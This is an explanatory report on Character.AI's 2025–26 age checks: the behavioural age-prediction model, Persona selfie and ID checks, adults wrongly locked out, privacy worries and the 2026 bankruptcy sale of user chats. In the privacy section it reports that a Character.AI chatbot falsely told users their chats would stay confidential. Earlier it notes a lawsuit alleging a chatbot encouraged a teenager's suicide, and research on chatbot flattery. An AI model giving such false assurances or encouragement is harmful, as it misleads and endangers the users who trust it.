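# Character.AI's age checks of 2025–26 and the adults they locked out

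## What did Character.AI change in late 2025, and how did it check ages?

Character.AI is a website and phone app where people chat with AI characters, some of which imitate celebrities, historical figures or people from fiction. Users create many of the characters by writing a name, a description and some sample dialogue. A large language model, software that learns patterns from huge amounts of text, predicts what the character would answer. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two former Google engineers, founded the company behind it, Character Technologies, in 2021. They opened the website to the public in September 2022 and released the app in May 2023, according to the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), which began the state's lawsuit against the company and its founders.

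On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would close its main feature, open-ended chat, to everyone under 18. In open-ended chat, users have unscripted conversations with a character. To find its under-18 users, the company introduced age checks, which also mistook some adults for minors and locked them out. In October 2026 the company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, a US procedure that lets a business keep operating under a court's supervision while it reorganises or sells itself. The platform was still running at that point. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company wrote that it expected to complete a sale by the end of November or early December, and that it would wind the platform down if no workable bid came in.

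### What the company knew about ages before the change

For its first three years, Character.AI required new users to enter a date of birth but did not check it. The minimum age was generally 13. The company kept each user's birth date, which reappeared in the app's network traffic in later sessions. The Kentucky Attorney General alleges that the company also tracked usage by age group, with figures for declared minors and for children under 13.

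From 2024, users who gave an age between 13 and 17 got a separate language model, which the company had designed to be less likely to produce sensitive material. In March 2025 it added Parental Insights, which showed parents how long their child spent on the platform and with which characters, but only if the teenager invited them. The Verge's *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats* noted that these protections relied on a self-reported age, which is easy to fake. Character.AI prohibited users from changing their age after sign-up or opening a new account with a different one. That rule might stop a 15-year-old who had answered honestly from later claiming to be older, but it wouldn't stop one who gave a false birth year at sign-up.

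By 2025, Character.AI had a birth date of doubtful accuracy for each account. It also had a lot of evidence about who was using the account, from their conversations, choice of characters and pattern of use. Its new system used this evidence to check the birth date.

### The pressure on the company, and the reasons it gave

In 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who died by suicide after becoming obsessed with one of Character.AI's chatbots. She alleges that the chatbot encouraged him. Other parents followed with claims of wrongful death, negligence and deceptive trade practices, and they sued the founders and Google as well as the company. The Texas Attorney General opened investigations into Character.AI and fourteen other companies over their privacy and safety practices for minors. Several more states began inquiries after Garcia's lawsuit, according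 to a notice that a coalition of attorneys general later filed in the bankruptcy case, described in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). A federal bill to ban AI companions for minors appeared the day before the announcement.

The company's announcement mentioned regulators but not the lawsuits. In the explanation quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), the company cited recent news reports and regulators' questions about what teenagers might encounter in their chats. The BBC's *Character.ai to ban teens from talking to its AI chatbots* reported that the company said it had also listened to safety experts and parents. Futurism quoted the company's further concern that open-ended chat in general might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". This concedes that its earlier measures for minors might not be enough, since they all either filtered what the characters said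 or reported use to parents. If long conversations with a chatbot can harm a teenager whatever the chatbot says, better filters don't solve the problem. Futurism also observed that the announcement cited no internal safety research.

In an interview with TIME, Karandeep Anand, who became chief executive in June 2025, denied that the legal cases had anything to do with the timing of the ban and stressed that Garcia's lawsuit was filed before he arrived. He said one factor was new evidence that the long-term effects of talking to chatbots could be unhealthy or were poorly understood. He pointed to research by OpenAI and Anthropic on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with their users.

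Anand's denial is hard to take entirely at face value. The lawsuit came before him, but it may still have weighed on the company when he took over, and the company's own announcement gave as a reason questions from regulators, some of which grew out of that lawsuit. Still, nothing public contradicts him on the timing, and he could have been worried about both the research and the courts. Anand also didn't treat the ban as permanent. He told TIME he was "pretty sure" that typed chat for minors would return once the technology allowed better safeguards.

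### The timetable

The restrictions began on the day of the announcement. Users whom the company identified as under 18 could now spend two hours a day in open-ended chat. That allowance would "ramp down" over the following weeks, according to the company statement that Fortune (2025) published, until it reached zero on 25 November. (The Kentucky complaint gives the date as 24 November.)

Minors kept their accounts, although some early coverage wrongly described them as leaving the app. They could still reread old conversations, create characters, and make videos and other content with them, but they could no longer write to a character and get an answer. Chatting was most of what people came for, and Anand acknowledged to The Verge that users spent a "much smaller percentage" of their time on everything else.

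The company offered a substitute called Stories, a guided form of fiction in which the user picks a scenario and characters and chooses a path through the plot. In its October statement, it had promised stories in general terms, along with videos and streams. Stories was open to under-18s by 8 January 2026, when Kentucky sued and objected in its complaint to romantic and violent material in Stories.

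The age checks arrived more slowly than the ban. On 31 October, Anand said on Reddit that they would start in the United States and expand country by country, reaching all countries over "the next few months", according to PiunikaWeb (2025), a site that covers app faults and updates. On 25 November, the day of the cut-off, the checks were still only in the United States. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that day that users in Brazil, Canada and New Zealand were comparing notes on Reddit because none of them had seen an age-check prompt. On its support page, the company said that the feature was "not available yet" outside the United States and that users there didn't need to do anything, but it gave no dates.

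Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, tells parents that under-18s have had no open-ended chat since 25 November 2025, so the ban evidently applied there. But without the new checks, the company would have had little besides users' declared birth dates to enforce it. The same seems to have been true in Britain for some time. An undated guide on Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, gives a minimum age of 16, says the company is still working on the ban, and warns that there is no age verification and that users can easily enter a fake age.

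### The checks, step by step

Age assurance is the general name for any method of establishing how old a user is. The birth-date box is the weakest form of it. Character.AI added three more:

- Age prediction is a guess, from account data and behaviour, at whether a user is under 18.
- Facial age estimation is a guess by software at a person's age from a selfie.
- An ID check confirms the age from a government document.

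The company built the age prediction model itself and hired Persona, an identity-verification firm, for the selfie and ID checks. *Verifying Age*, a Persona help article, lists the methods the firm sells and recommends a similar sequence, starting with those that require little from the user and bringing in documents "only when necessary". The article also acknowledges that no single technology is perfectly accurate for everybody.

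Character.AI ran every account, old and new, through an age-prediction model. According to The Verge, the model combined the types of characters a user chose to chat with and other information from the site and third parties. Ars Technica's *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users* adds the conversations themselves and data from connected social media accounts. PiunikaWeb mentions login information. These broad categories don't show which details counted or how heavily. OpenAI, which runs a similar system for ChatGPT and also uses Persona as the fallback, is a little more specific. Its *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists the general topics a person talks about, the times of day they use the service and how long the account has existed.

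If the model classified a user as an adult, the user saw no prompt and did not have to prove their age. This is probably why some American adults told other users that they had never encountered the checks.

If it classified the user as a minor, the account moved to the under-18 version right away, and the user could dispute the decision only afterwards. A Character.AI employee confirmed this order of events on the company's Reddit forum, r/CharacterAI. Until 25 November, the move meant the teen model and the shrinking daily allowance. From then on, it meant a lockout, the loss of all open-ended chat.

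A user who objected could send Persona a selfie. If the software estimated with high confidence that the face belonged to someone over 18, the user got full access back.

If the software could not determine a user's age with enough confidence, Persona asked for a government ID. Character.AI said it would never see these documents and that Persona would delete them after a week.

Users who believed that the company had put them in the wrong age group could also file a support ticket to ask for a correction. Tickets mattered more in the first weeks than the design suggests, because parts of the process were missing for some users. The option to verify one's age was in the settings under "Advanced", but PiunikaWeb found on 25 November that it did not appear for everyone. It also reported that some adults misclassified as minors had no way to present an ID.

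Anand also wrote on Reddit that the company was working with the Google Play and Google sign-in teams to use the age checks Google already carries out. The aim was to reduce false positives, meaning adults classified as minors. If Google has already established that an account holder is an adult, that is far better evidence of age than which fictional characters the person likes, and the person would not have to take a selfie. At the end of October 2025 this was still a plan, and it could only help people who used Google's store or signed in with a Google account.

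The selfie and ID checks could correct a false positive, because an adult wrongly classified as a minor had a reason to complete them. They could not catch a minor whom the model classified as an adult, because that user never reached them. Catching minors therefore depended on the birth date and the prediction model. When The Verge asked Anand whether someone could always get around such checks, he said "the answer is always yes" and described the goal as better accuracy, short of 100 percent. In January 2026, Kentucky's attorney general alleged that the restriction in practice reached only users who reported being under 18.

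### How many users were minors

Two public figures put the share of self-declared minors below 10 percent. Anand told The Verge in October 2025 that "sub-10 percent" of users reported being under 18, which would be somewhat fewer than two million of the service's roughly 20 million monthly users. Bot Mutiny reports that people had created more than 21.6 million US accounts by 13 March 2025, and that more than 2.1 million of those, or 9.7 percent, had a declared age under 18. These numbers come from company records that Kentucky cited in its complaint and the coalition of attorneys general repeated in the bankruptcy case.

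The two figures measure slightly different things. One is a share of current users, and the other counts every American account opened up to that date, including abandoned and second accounts. Both rely on the birth dates users entered in the same box, so false dates affect both figures, and their closeness doesn't confirm either one.

Users who lied about their age would mostly have been minors claiming to be adults. A teenager who did so got the unrestricted model and no usage reports to parents, while an adult had little to gain from claiming to be 15. The attorneys general told the court that the company had probably misclassified a significant amount of minors' data as adult data, because it lacked adequate checks between 2022 and 2025. If one in ten of the remaining 19.5 million US accounts belonged to a minor, minors would hold about four million accounts, or 19 percent of the total.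 The one-in-ten rate is only an illustration, since nobody has published a real one. Anand said that the company could not know the "real numbers" until it began using the prediction model.

He also said that the number of under-18 users had already fallen during 2025, as the company tightened its rules for them, and that they had gone to other, less safe platforms. Some surely had, but the number would also fall if teenagers abandoned accounts with honest birth dates and opened new ones with false dates. The company forbade this, but it would have been hard to detect if the company had only a birth date to go on.

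## Why were adults taken for minors, and what did they report?

Adults on Character.AI lost open-ended chat when the age prediction model classified them as minors, and they stayed locked out if the selfie and ID checks failed to correct the mistake. Both the model and the selfie software were most likely to misclassify people who had just turned 18.

### Guessing age from behaviour

The prediction model relied on evidence such as a user's choice of characters. At best, such evidence reflects habits that are more common among teenagers but shared by plenty of adults, so it doesn't establish anyone's age. Sherwood News named Yor Forger and Itoshi Rin among the platform's popular characters, and both come from Japanese comics that adults read too. A 16-year-old and a 24-year-old who spend their evenings talking to Itoshi Rin may leave very similar records.

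Character.AI's young audience made it harder to tell adults from minors. The company told TIME that Generations Z and Alpha were the core of its more than six million daily users. By the usual definition, the oldest members of Generation Z were about 28 in 2025, so many of the platform's adults were in their late teens and twenties. Telling a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old by what they do online is much harder than telling a 15-year-old from a 45-year-old. An account's history could add to the problem, since someone who joined at 16 and had just turned 18 would have had most of their recorded conversations as a minor.

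Character.AI doesn't appear to have published an error rate for its age model. Rescorla, Arnao and Cooper (2026) listed it among seven companies that estimate age from behaviour in *Age Assurance Online*, a technical assessment for the Knight-Georgetown Institute at Georgetown University. They rated the method's accuracy "Unknown" and found little independent research on it. They wrote that to get reliable figures, platforms would have to give outside evaluators their data and algorithms, or run their own tests and let independent auditors check them. Discord, which also estimates age from patterns of use, tells its users that "a small percent" of accounts will be placed in the wrong group, which could still be a lot of people on a service with millions of users.

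### Guessing age from a face

The evidence about facial age estimation is much better. The software learns from photographs of people whose ages are known, and then gives a new face either a single estimated age or a probability for each possible age. The company using it decides how old a person must appear to pass. Nobody's face changes much on their 18th birthday, so the software has the most trouble telling minors from adults when they are close to 18.

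The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs a continuing public test of these systems, reports that the most accurate algorithm in 2014 was wrong by 4.3 years on average. By 2025 the best of 33 systems had an average error of 2.7 years, according to Rescorla and colleagues. Progress since then has been gradual. In the February 2026 update, the lowest average error for South Asian women was 2.5 years, according to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*.

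Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that in a later NIST update, one leading algorithm, Entrust's Onfido, had a "false negative rate" of 6 percent for women and 12.8 percent for men. In a test for adulthood, a false negative would be an adult whom the software rejects, though the same mistake is a false positive in a search for minors. The rate depends heavily on the age limit and on the ages of the people tested, so we can't infer from it what share of adults would have failed Character.AI's selfie check.

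NIST's pictures come from sources such as visa applications and border crossings, and many are small and poorly lit. Phone cameras take better pictures. An independent Australian test of software from Yoti, an age-check company, found an average error of only 1.0 years for 18-year-olds. But with the limit set at 18, the software rejected more than half of the 18-year-olds and accepted a quarter of the 17-year-olds. Character.AI used Persona, not Yoti, but any system that estimates age from faces has the same difficulty near the limit.

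Companies usually respond by adding a buffer, so users have to appear some years older than the legal limit. Rescorla and colleagues say that two years is typical and that Yoti advises three to five for businesses such as gambling. With a two-year buffer, a 19-year-old fails even if the software estimates their age perfectly. Persona's guide gives a similar example, in which someone with an estimated age of 18.1 goes on to an ID check.

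The problem shrinks quickly with age. *Understanding age assurance accuracy*, a 2026 post on Eric Rescorla's blog Educated Guesswork, uses Yoti's figures for an age limit of 20, at which the software rejected only 0.12 percent of 30-year-olds. So if the prediction model took a 30-year-old for a minor, a working selfie check should nearly always have corrected the mistake.

Rescorla and colleagues report that age-estimation systems are more accurate for people with lighter skin and that error rates are generally higher for women than for men. The estimates are also unstable. When NIST ran 13 algorithms on a one-minute video of a 58-year-old man, his estimated age varied from frame to frame. An adult or a 17-year-old who fails once may therefore pass on a second try.

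An ID would settle most of the remaining cases, but not everyone has one. According to Rescorla's post, around 9 percent of US adults and more than a third of 18-year-olds don't have a valid driver's licence. He estimates that about 20 percent of 18-year-olds could pass neither a selfie check nor an ID check. The estimate assumes that looking young and lacking a licence are unrelated, and it doesn't account for people who could show a passport instead.

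### How a small error rate can catch many adults

Suppose that a service has 900 adult users and 100 minors, and that its model wrongly flags 5 percent of the adults and correctly flags 90 percent of the minors. (These numbers are hypothetical, since Character.AI's real ones aren't public.) The model flags 45 adults and 90 minors, so a third of the people it flags are adults. That share is much higher than the 5 percent error rate because the service has nine times as many adults as minors.

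The company can change the balance by moving the threshold, the level of suspicion at which the model flags an account:

| Threshold | Adults wrongly flagged | Minors caught | Minors missed | Adults as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 9 (1%) | 60 | 40 | 13% |
| Middle | 45 (5%) | 90 | 10 | 33% |
| Strict | 135 (15%) | 97 | 3 | 58% |

Changing the setting cannot reduce both missed minors and wrongly flagged adults at once. To reduce both, the company needs a better model or better evidence, such as the age data it hoped to get from Google. In late 2025 it also had strong reasons to choose a strict setting, because missing a minor could lead to another lawsuit, while wrongly flagging an adult would probably lead only to a support ticket.

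Suppose a selfie clears 90 percent of the wrongly flagged adults. At the middle setting, 40 or 41 of the 45 would regain access, and four or five would still need to show an ID. At the same rates, out of a million adult accounts, 50,000 would be flagged and 5,000 would still be locked out after the selfie.

The 90 percent figure is probably too high, because the two steps tend to misjudge the same people. An adult whose habits resemble a teenager's is likely to be young, and the selfie software has trouble classifying young adults. If all 45 were 18-year-olds and the software performed as Yoti's did in Australia, more than 22 would fail.

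The proportion of minors matters too. If most minors left and only 20 of the 1,000 accounts belonged to minors, the same model would flag 49 adults and 18 minors. Nearly three quarters of the people it flagged would be adults, even though it was just as accurate as before.

### The warnings of November 2025

About a week before the 25 November cut-off, many adults reported pop-up warnings that they would lose access to chats in a week. PiunikaWeb's Dwayne Cubbins collected their posts from Reddit. One came from an 18-year-old who subscribed to Character.AI Plus and posted a screenshot of the warning. Another adult had received the pop-up but couldn't find the age-verification tab anywhere in the app. Others couldn't find it either, and logging out, clearing their data and updating the app didn't help.

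A community moderator sent them to a support article, which said the company was introducing the feature gradually. According to the article, users who hadn't seen the pop-up wouldn't have the "Advanced" setting and didn't need to do anything yet. As Cubbins noted, this didn't help people who had seen the pop-up and had a deadline but no way to meet it. The company also suggested filing a support ticket. On Reddit, Anand had already proposed using Google's age data to reduce false positives, but that plan didn't give anyone a working button in November.

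Some of the people who got a warning may not have been misclassified. Commenters on Reddit suspected that the company had sent the same reminder to many accounts, including some that the model had never flagged. They suggested using the app for two hours to see whether a time limit appeared. A user who could keep chatting was probably still in the adult group.

### Time limits and read-only accounts in 2026

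The complaints continued in 2026, but there is less evidence for them. *Character AI Age Verification Error Blocks My Messages*, posted on the Turkish consumer-complaints site Şikayetvar on 24 March, describes a week of interruptions in the iPhone app. After about an hour of chatting, the app showed a "Break time!" message with a countdown, saying that users over 18 could verify their age in the settings. The writer tried, but the check ended in an error, and they couldn't send messages for hours at a time. They say support replied "okay" and did nothing else.

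This doesn't match the announced policy, under which minors should have had no open-ended chat by then. The company may have used a softer limit in some countries, or the app may have been faulty. The writer never gives their age, so they might have been an adult whom the model had misclassified or a teenager whom it had classified correctly.

Reports of failed face scans and read-only accounts are even harder to check. Robo Rhythms' *Character AI Locked Your Account* describes long-standing users who found their chats read-only in April 2026 and had to scan their faces, after which some had to show ID. The site's *Character AI Age Verification When the Selfie Locks You Out* describes adults who failed the selfie check and remained in "view-only mode". Both articles paraphrase unnamed users and recommend rival apps that don't ask for ID, so the site has a commercial interest in making the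 problem look common. The reports are plausible because the checks would treat an adult who failed them this way, but they are poor evidence that it happened often.

### How many of them were wrongly classified?

Many people who complained about the age checks had a problem other than misclassification. Some got only a general notice, and they lost nothing if the model still classified them as adults. Others ran into software faults, such as a missing button or a failed scan. These faults could keep a misclassified adult locked out, but they don't show that the model had made a mistake. According to Hindustan Times' *Character AI down* (2026), thousands of people reported trouble with the app on 12 August 2026, and many said it had "kicked out" users who entered their date of birth. That was an outage, so it isn't evidence of how well the company estimated ages.

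Other adults refused the check. In the week after the announcement, a 20-year-old wrote on Reddit that they would never give an ID to a chatbot site and that this was "the end of C.AI" for them. Futurism's Maggie Harrison Dupré quotes the comment in *Character.AI Users in Full Meltdown After Minors Banned From Chats*. The user didn't mention being flagged by the model, and they might never have been asked for an ID, since the company requested one only after a flag and an inconclusive selfie.

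Apart from those cases, some adults very probably did lose access by mistake. These methods make such mistakes likely, and the company expected false positives. But individual cases are hard to confirm. Even the 18-year-old subscriber's case is uncertain, because somebody born in December 2007 would still have been 17 in November 2025, and a subscription doesn't prove that the subscriber is an adult. Minors who were locked out also have a reason to pose as adults on Reddit.

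The number of posts is also a poor guide to how common the problem was. People who lose something are more likely to post than people who notice no change, which makes lockouts look more frequent than they were. But some adults will have cleared themselves with a selfie or left without telling anyone. Nobody outside the company seems to have counted the cases. Character.AI and Persona could have established a minimum by counting the flagged users who later proved with an ID that they were adults, but neither company appears to have published that figure.

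### The fall in monthly users

Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users in October 2025, a figure that also appears in Sacra's undated analysis for investors, *Character.AI unit economics mismatch*. A year later it had about 12 million, according to a sworn declaration by Colin M. Adams, its chief executive at the time of the bankruptcy (reported in Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*). If the two figures are comparable, the platform lost 40 percent of its monthly users.

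This loss of users should not be attributed to lockouts of adults. The company had deliberately taken its main feature away from minors, and Anand accepted that people would leave as a result. "If it means some users churn, then some users churn," he told TIME. Declared minors were somewhat fewer than two million of the 20 million. Even if all of them left, at least six million of the other 18 million or so left too. For mistaken lockouts to explain all of that, the checks would have had to drive away about one in three of those users. There is no sign of lockouts on that scale in the complaints, and at first the checks ran only in the United States. Some of the six million would also have been minors who had given a false birth date, whom the company meant to exclude.

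Adverts gave adults another reason to leave. Character.AI introduced them in mid-2025, and its monthly advertising revenue rose from about $0.5 million that July to about $2.5 million in August 2026. In February 2026 users complained of adverts in the middle of their conversations, though PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that a bug might have caused some of these adverts. A review on Google Play's *Character AI* page complained that adverts were now everywhere, and 208 people marked it as helpful. The company replied that the service was expensive to run and that adverts helped to keep it free.

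In March, Character.AI announced limits for free users on several core features, including "swipes", which produce alternative replies, and the button that makes a character continue (PiunikaWeb, 2026). In May, 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’* described a user revolt on Reddit. Its subheading listed adverts, usage limits, guardrails and a smaller choice of models as grievances, but not age checks.

Rijo points out that the declaration doesn't say whether the company counted the 12 million users before or after it removed minors from open-ended chat. The declaration also mentions "tens of millions of users", which is consistent with the 12 million figure only if that phrase includes people who no longer use the service every month.

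## What were the privacy objections, and were they answered?

Many users said they would rather leave Character.AI than prove their age. They mostly feared that a document given to a chatbot site would leak. Age prediction raised a different problem because it analysed the conversations of people who had never submitted a document. Verification could also link users' real names to chats they had thought were anonymous. In October 2026, the company went bankrupt and put the chats up for sale.

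### Could a selfie or an ID leak?

In the week after the announcement, Harrison Dupré found adults on r/CharacterAI who liked the idea of a platform without children but distrusted the enforcement. One wrote that they would never give an ID to a third-party service, "trustworthy or not". The 20-year-old who said they were leaving asked why they should risk identity theft for a "replaceable app".

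Many objectors cited recent leaks at Discord and at Tea, an app where women warn each other about men they have dated. In September 2025 an intruder broke into the systems of one of Discord's customer service providers. Discord estimated that the breach might have exposed government ID photos of about 70,000 users, which the provider had used to review age appeals. Tea's breach, in July 2025, exposed about 72,000 images, including about 13,000 selfies and ID photos that users had submitted to verify their accounts. Tea had promised to delete verification selfies right after the check.

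Discord says the firms running its age checks had no part in the breach, and that it no longer works with the provider involved. This is somewhat reassuring about specialists like Persona. But the documents leaked from the appeals process, and Character.AI also invited users to dispute their age group through support tickets. An ID attached to a ticket would have bypassed Persona, and the promises about how Persona handles documents might not have covered it.

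Anand and the company had promised on Reddit that Character.AI would never see IDs and that Persona would delete them after a week. They also said that most users would not need to provide anything extra (PiunikaWeb, 2025).

The claim about most users is plausible. In the hypothetical example above, only one adult in 200 would have had to show an ID. Deletion after a week also limits the damage from a breach. If 1,000 people a week submitted IDs, a thief who broke in after a year would find about 1,000 documents, compared with 52,000 if Persona had kept them all. Deletion doesn't help the people whose IDs are on file that week, and it only works if the IDs are in fact deleted.

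Persona's own policy neither confirms nor contradicts the one-week limit. Persona says on its privacy page that it generally processes information on behalf of the organisation that requested the check. Anthropic, another client, says that Persona holds the IDs and selfies from its checks, but that Anthropic decides how long to keep them. The limit for Character.AI would therefore depend on its instructions to Persona, which neither company appears to have published.

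The reply was weakest on selfies, because more people would have needed to submit a selfie than an ID, yet the one-week promise mentioned only IDs. In its help article on age checks, Persona recommends that clients delete biometric data from a selfie as soon as the software has determined an age, but this general advice doesn't establish what happened to the selfie data of Character.AI's users.

Discord later adopted a stricter rule, requiring in 2026 that any partner offering facial age estimation run the software entirely on the user's device, so that neither Discord nor the partner receives the scan. Users then don't have to trust a promise to delete their selfies, as they did with Character.AI, whose process had them submit selfies to Persona. Discord had briefly tried Persona in Britain earlier in 2026 before dropping it.

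Persona has since accepted part of the complaint. In a May post, Persona (2026) wrote that applying fraud-prevention techniques to age checks is "often an overreach", because companies can assess age while collecting and storing less. The post promotes a newer Persona product, so the company had a commercial reason to say this. The statement is still unusual for a firm that sells ID checks, and it supports the users who thought an ID was too much to ask for access to a chatbot.

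### Guessing an age from private conversations

Character.AI responded to concerns about IDs by pointing to its age-prediction model, but the model also reduced users' privacy, even for those who were never asked to verify their age.

Character.AI disclosed the model's inputs only in broad terms, though Ars Technica reported that they included conversations. The company doesn't seem to have said whether the model analysed the full text or only something like a list of topics, or how long it kept the results.

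An age model can work without message text. Discord's model uses how long an account has existed, whether it has a payment method on file, what types of servers the user has joined and general patterns of activity. Discord says it does not use message content. Character.AI could have tried something similar, but even without the text, a record of someone's long nightly sessions with a character playing a therapist or a jealous husband is intimate.

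The company's published replies offered no way to opt out of age prediction. An opt-out would have been hard to combine with the ban, since minors would have had a strong reason to use it. In a court filing of October 2026, the company said that people in the UK and the EU could opt out of having their data used to train its models, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). That opt-out didn't cover age prediction, and it wasn't available to the Americans who were the first to face the checks.

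Character.AI was processing chats in bulk before it began predicting ages. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) cites the company's training disclosure, which says that it trains its models on users' interactions and that this data may contain personal information. Age prediction put the chats to a new use, but no one has shown that it gave a new group of people access to them.

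Some users may not have known that the company used their chats. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) describes a court filing by the US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcy cases. According to the filing, when users asked a Character.AI chatbot whether their conversations would be shared, it replied, "Not without your explicit permission." It also called itself a "safe, confidential space". The chatbot's statements didn't match the company's policy.

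The objection to age prediction was basically right, and the company never really answered it. Age prediction probably did less practical harm than a leaked ID would, at least while the company kept the chats to itself.

### Could verification put a name to the chats?

A user who submits an ID gives Persona their name, face and date of birth. Character.AI said it would not see the ID, but that leaves open what Persona sent back. OpenAI says that when ChatGPT users verify their age, it receives confirmation of whether they are adults and age-related information such as their date of birth, but not the ID. If Character.AI's arrangement was similar, a check would have added the result, and perhaps a confirmed date of birth, to the user's account.

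The account already held much more than that, including an email address, IP addresses, the full text of the chats and, for some subscribers, payment details. Sydney Saubestre, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Smalley that people can be identified from several months of detailed chats, even supposedly anonymous ones. Someone who had paid by card under their own name, or had told a character about their job and their divorce, lost little more anonymity by passing an age check.

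The objection is much stronger for a free user with a throwaway email address who had kept personal details out of the chats. An ID check could create the first direct link between that person's legal name and the account. Persona would hold that link, and a snooper would presumably need records from both companies to match the name to the conversations. If Persona deleted the ID after a week, the snooper would have little time to make the match.

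Companies can design age checks to reduce this risk. Discord says its vendors cannot connect a person's identity with their Discord account. Persona's newer product, Relay, lets someone prove their age without Persona learning which website they are using, and the website learns only that they are above the age limit. Persona advertises this as a feature, which suggests that its ordinary checks do not work that way. Character.AI offered no comparable guarantee in its public replies, and there is no sign that it adopted Relay.

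### The chats go up for sale

Critics in 2025 assumed the danger would come from a hacker or from Persona. After Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, it became possible that a new owner would buy the chats legally.

In *An Update on Character.ai*, the company told users that its privacy policy still protected their information and that they could delete their accounts or export their data. *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company considered it too expensive even to email all of its roughly 163 million current and past users, and planned to rely on its blog and the platform instead. An adult who had quit in 2025 rather than scan their face might easily have missed the news, and their old chats could still have been stored if they had never deleted their account.

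The privacy policy was less protective than the announcement suggested. The text reproduced by ConductAtlas allowed the company to disclose "certain information" in a merger or a sale of its assets. But the policy also told users, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration," and state attorneys general quoted that line against the company (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*). The US Trustee called the policy "ambiguous" and noted that the company had updated it on 1 July 2026, while already looking for a buyer. However, a version from August 2025 already had a clause about sales.

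That wording matters under US bankruptcy law. If the policy in force on the filing date forbids passing personal data to an unaffiliated company, a sale that breaks the policy needs a court hearing and a review by an independent privacy ombudsman. Character.AI argued that its policy permitted the transfer and that no ombudsman was necessary. On 30 October the judge encouraged the company to consider one but didn't require it. By 18 November the US Trustee had appointed Lucy Thomson as ombudsman. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026), citing North Carolina's attorney general, says the ombudsman must report to the court before any assets are transferred.

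Disney made the first offer, $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's technology. The licence left out users' data and chats, according to KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026).

Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, whose name seems to be a joke about the stock phrases of Character.AI's chatbots, made the opening bid for the platform itself. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reported that it offered $10 million in cash and would take on some liabilities. The bidder was one day old when Character.AI selected it. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but named the New York investment firm Octave Advisors after the judge made disclosure a condition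 of approving the bid.

*Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the contract of 16 November required a court order letting chats and account data move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". Character.AI's promises to the buyer about user consent and age assurance expired when the sale closed, and the buyer made no commitments about privacy or safety after that. Oregon's justice department added in a statement, *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026), that a buyer would have no duty to honour requests to delete data. A coalition of 42 attorneys general asked the court to reject the terms.

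The auction was originally scheduled for 23 November, with a hearing the next day. The company moved the auction to 1 December and announced the result on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs won the platform with a bid worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Another bidder, Immersive Holdings, would get the platform if that deal fell through, and Disney won its licence for $20 million. As of 5 December, the court had not approved either sale, and the hearing was due on 7 and 8 December. The company expected to close both deals around the end of the month.

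### What the buyer would get

Character.AI disputed reports that it was selling user data to a data buyer. It said the data would move with the platform so that people could keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. It also said no under-18 users' accounts or associated data would go to Smirks and Pangs.

Excluding minors' accounts meets one of the states' main demands, but it relies on the company knowing which accounts belong to minors. The announcement doesn't specify whether "under-18" refers to the declared birth date, the model's classification or both. If the model's classification counts, the sale might exclude the chats of an adult who refused the selfie check and stayed locked out. That adult might welcome the exclusion or lose years of writing. A 15-year-old who had entered a false birth year and been classified as an adult would have their chats transferred with the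 adults'.

A rule about under-18 users may also fail to protect chats written by children who have since become adults. Someone who was 17 in March 2025, for example, was an adult by the time of the auction. The attorneys general had asked for broader protection. According to Hong, they argued that state law bars the sale of chats that users created as minors.

Leaving chats out of the transfer also doesn't remove them from the AI models, which are part of the sale. Jones points out that models can retain personal information from their training data and that it can sometimes be recovered. The states asked the judge to exclude models trained on sensitive data. They cited cases in which the Federal Trade Commission made companies destroy such models, including a 2022 order against WW International over data from children under 13.

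Published descriptions of the data for sale mention chats, user profiles, IP addresses, location metadata and risk scores that the company had assigned to flagged users, but not selfies or IDs. If Persona kept to the one-week limit and never passed the documents to Character.AI, then Character.AI had no IDs to sell, apart from any that users had attached to support tickets. The record of whether each account belongs to an adult will very probably move with the adult accounts, because the new owner would need it to keep minors out of open-ended chat. The risk scores might also reflect a user's suspected age, but the company hasn't publicly explained what they measure.

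## Did the age checks protect teenagers?

Character.AI could already take open-ended chat away from minors who had entered their real birth dates. The new checks were meant to find minors who had claimed to be adults. The value of the checks depends mainly on how many of those minors they found and on what teenagers did after losing access.

### How families, campaigners and industry reacted

Many of the company's critics welcomed the ban but doubted that it would be enough. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for the families suing chatbot companies, said the ban "appears to be a big step" and that he had never seen a company take responsibility like this in 30 years of litigation. But Megan Garcia, whose son had died, called the company's age verification "meaningless without transparency of how this will be achieved", according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will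 Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025).

Meetali Jain, who runs the Tech Justice Law Project, thought an age limit was a good first step that should have come at launch. Her main objection was that it gave the company no new reason to design its chatbots differently, although they can manipulate adults too. She expected the next wave of lawsuits to focus on harm to adults.

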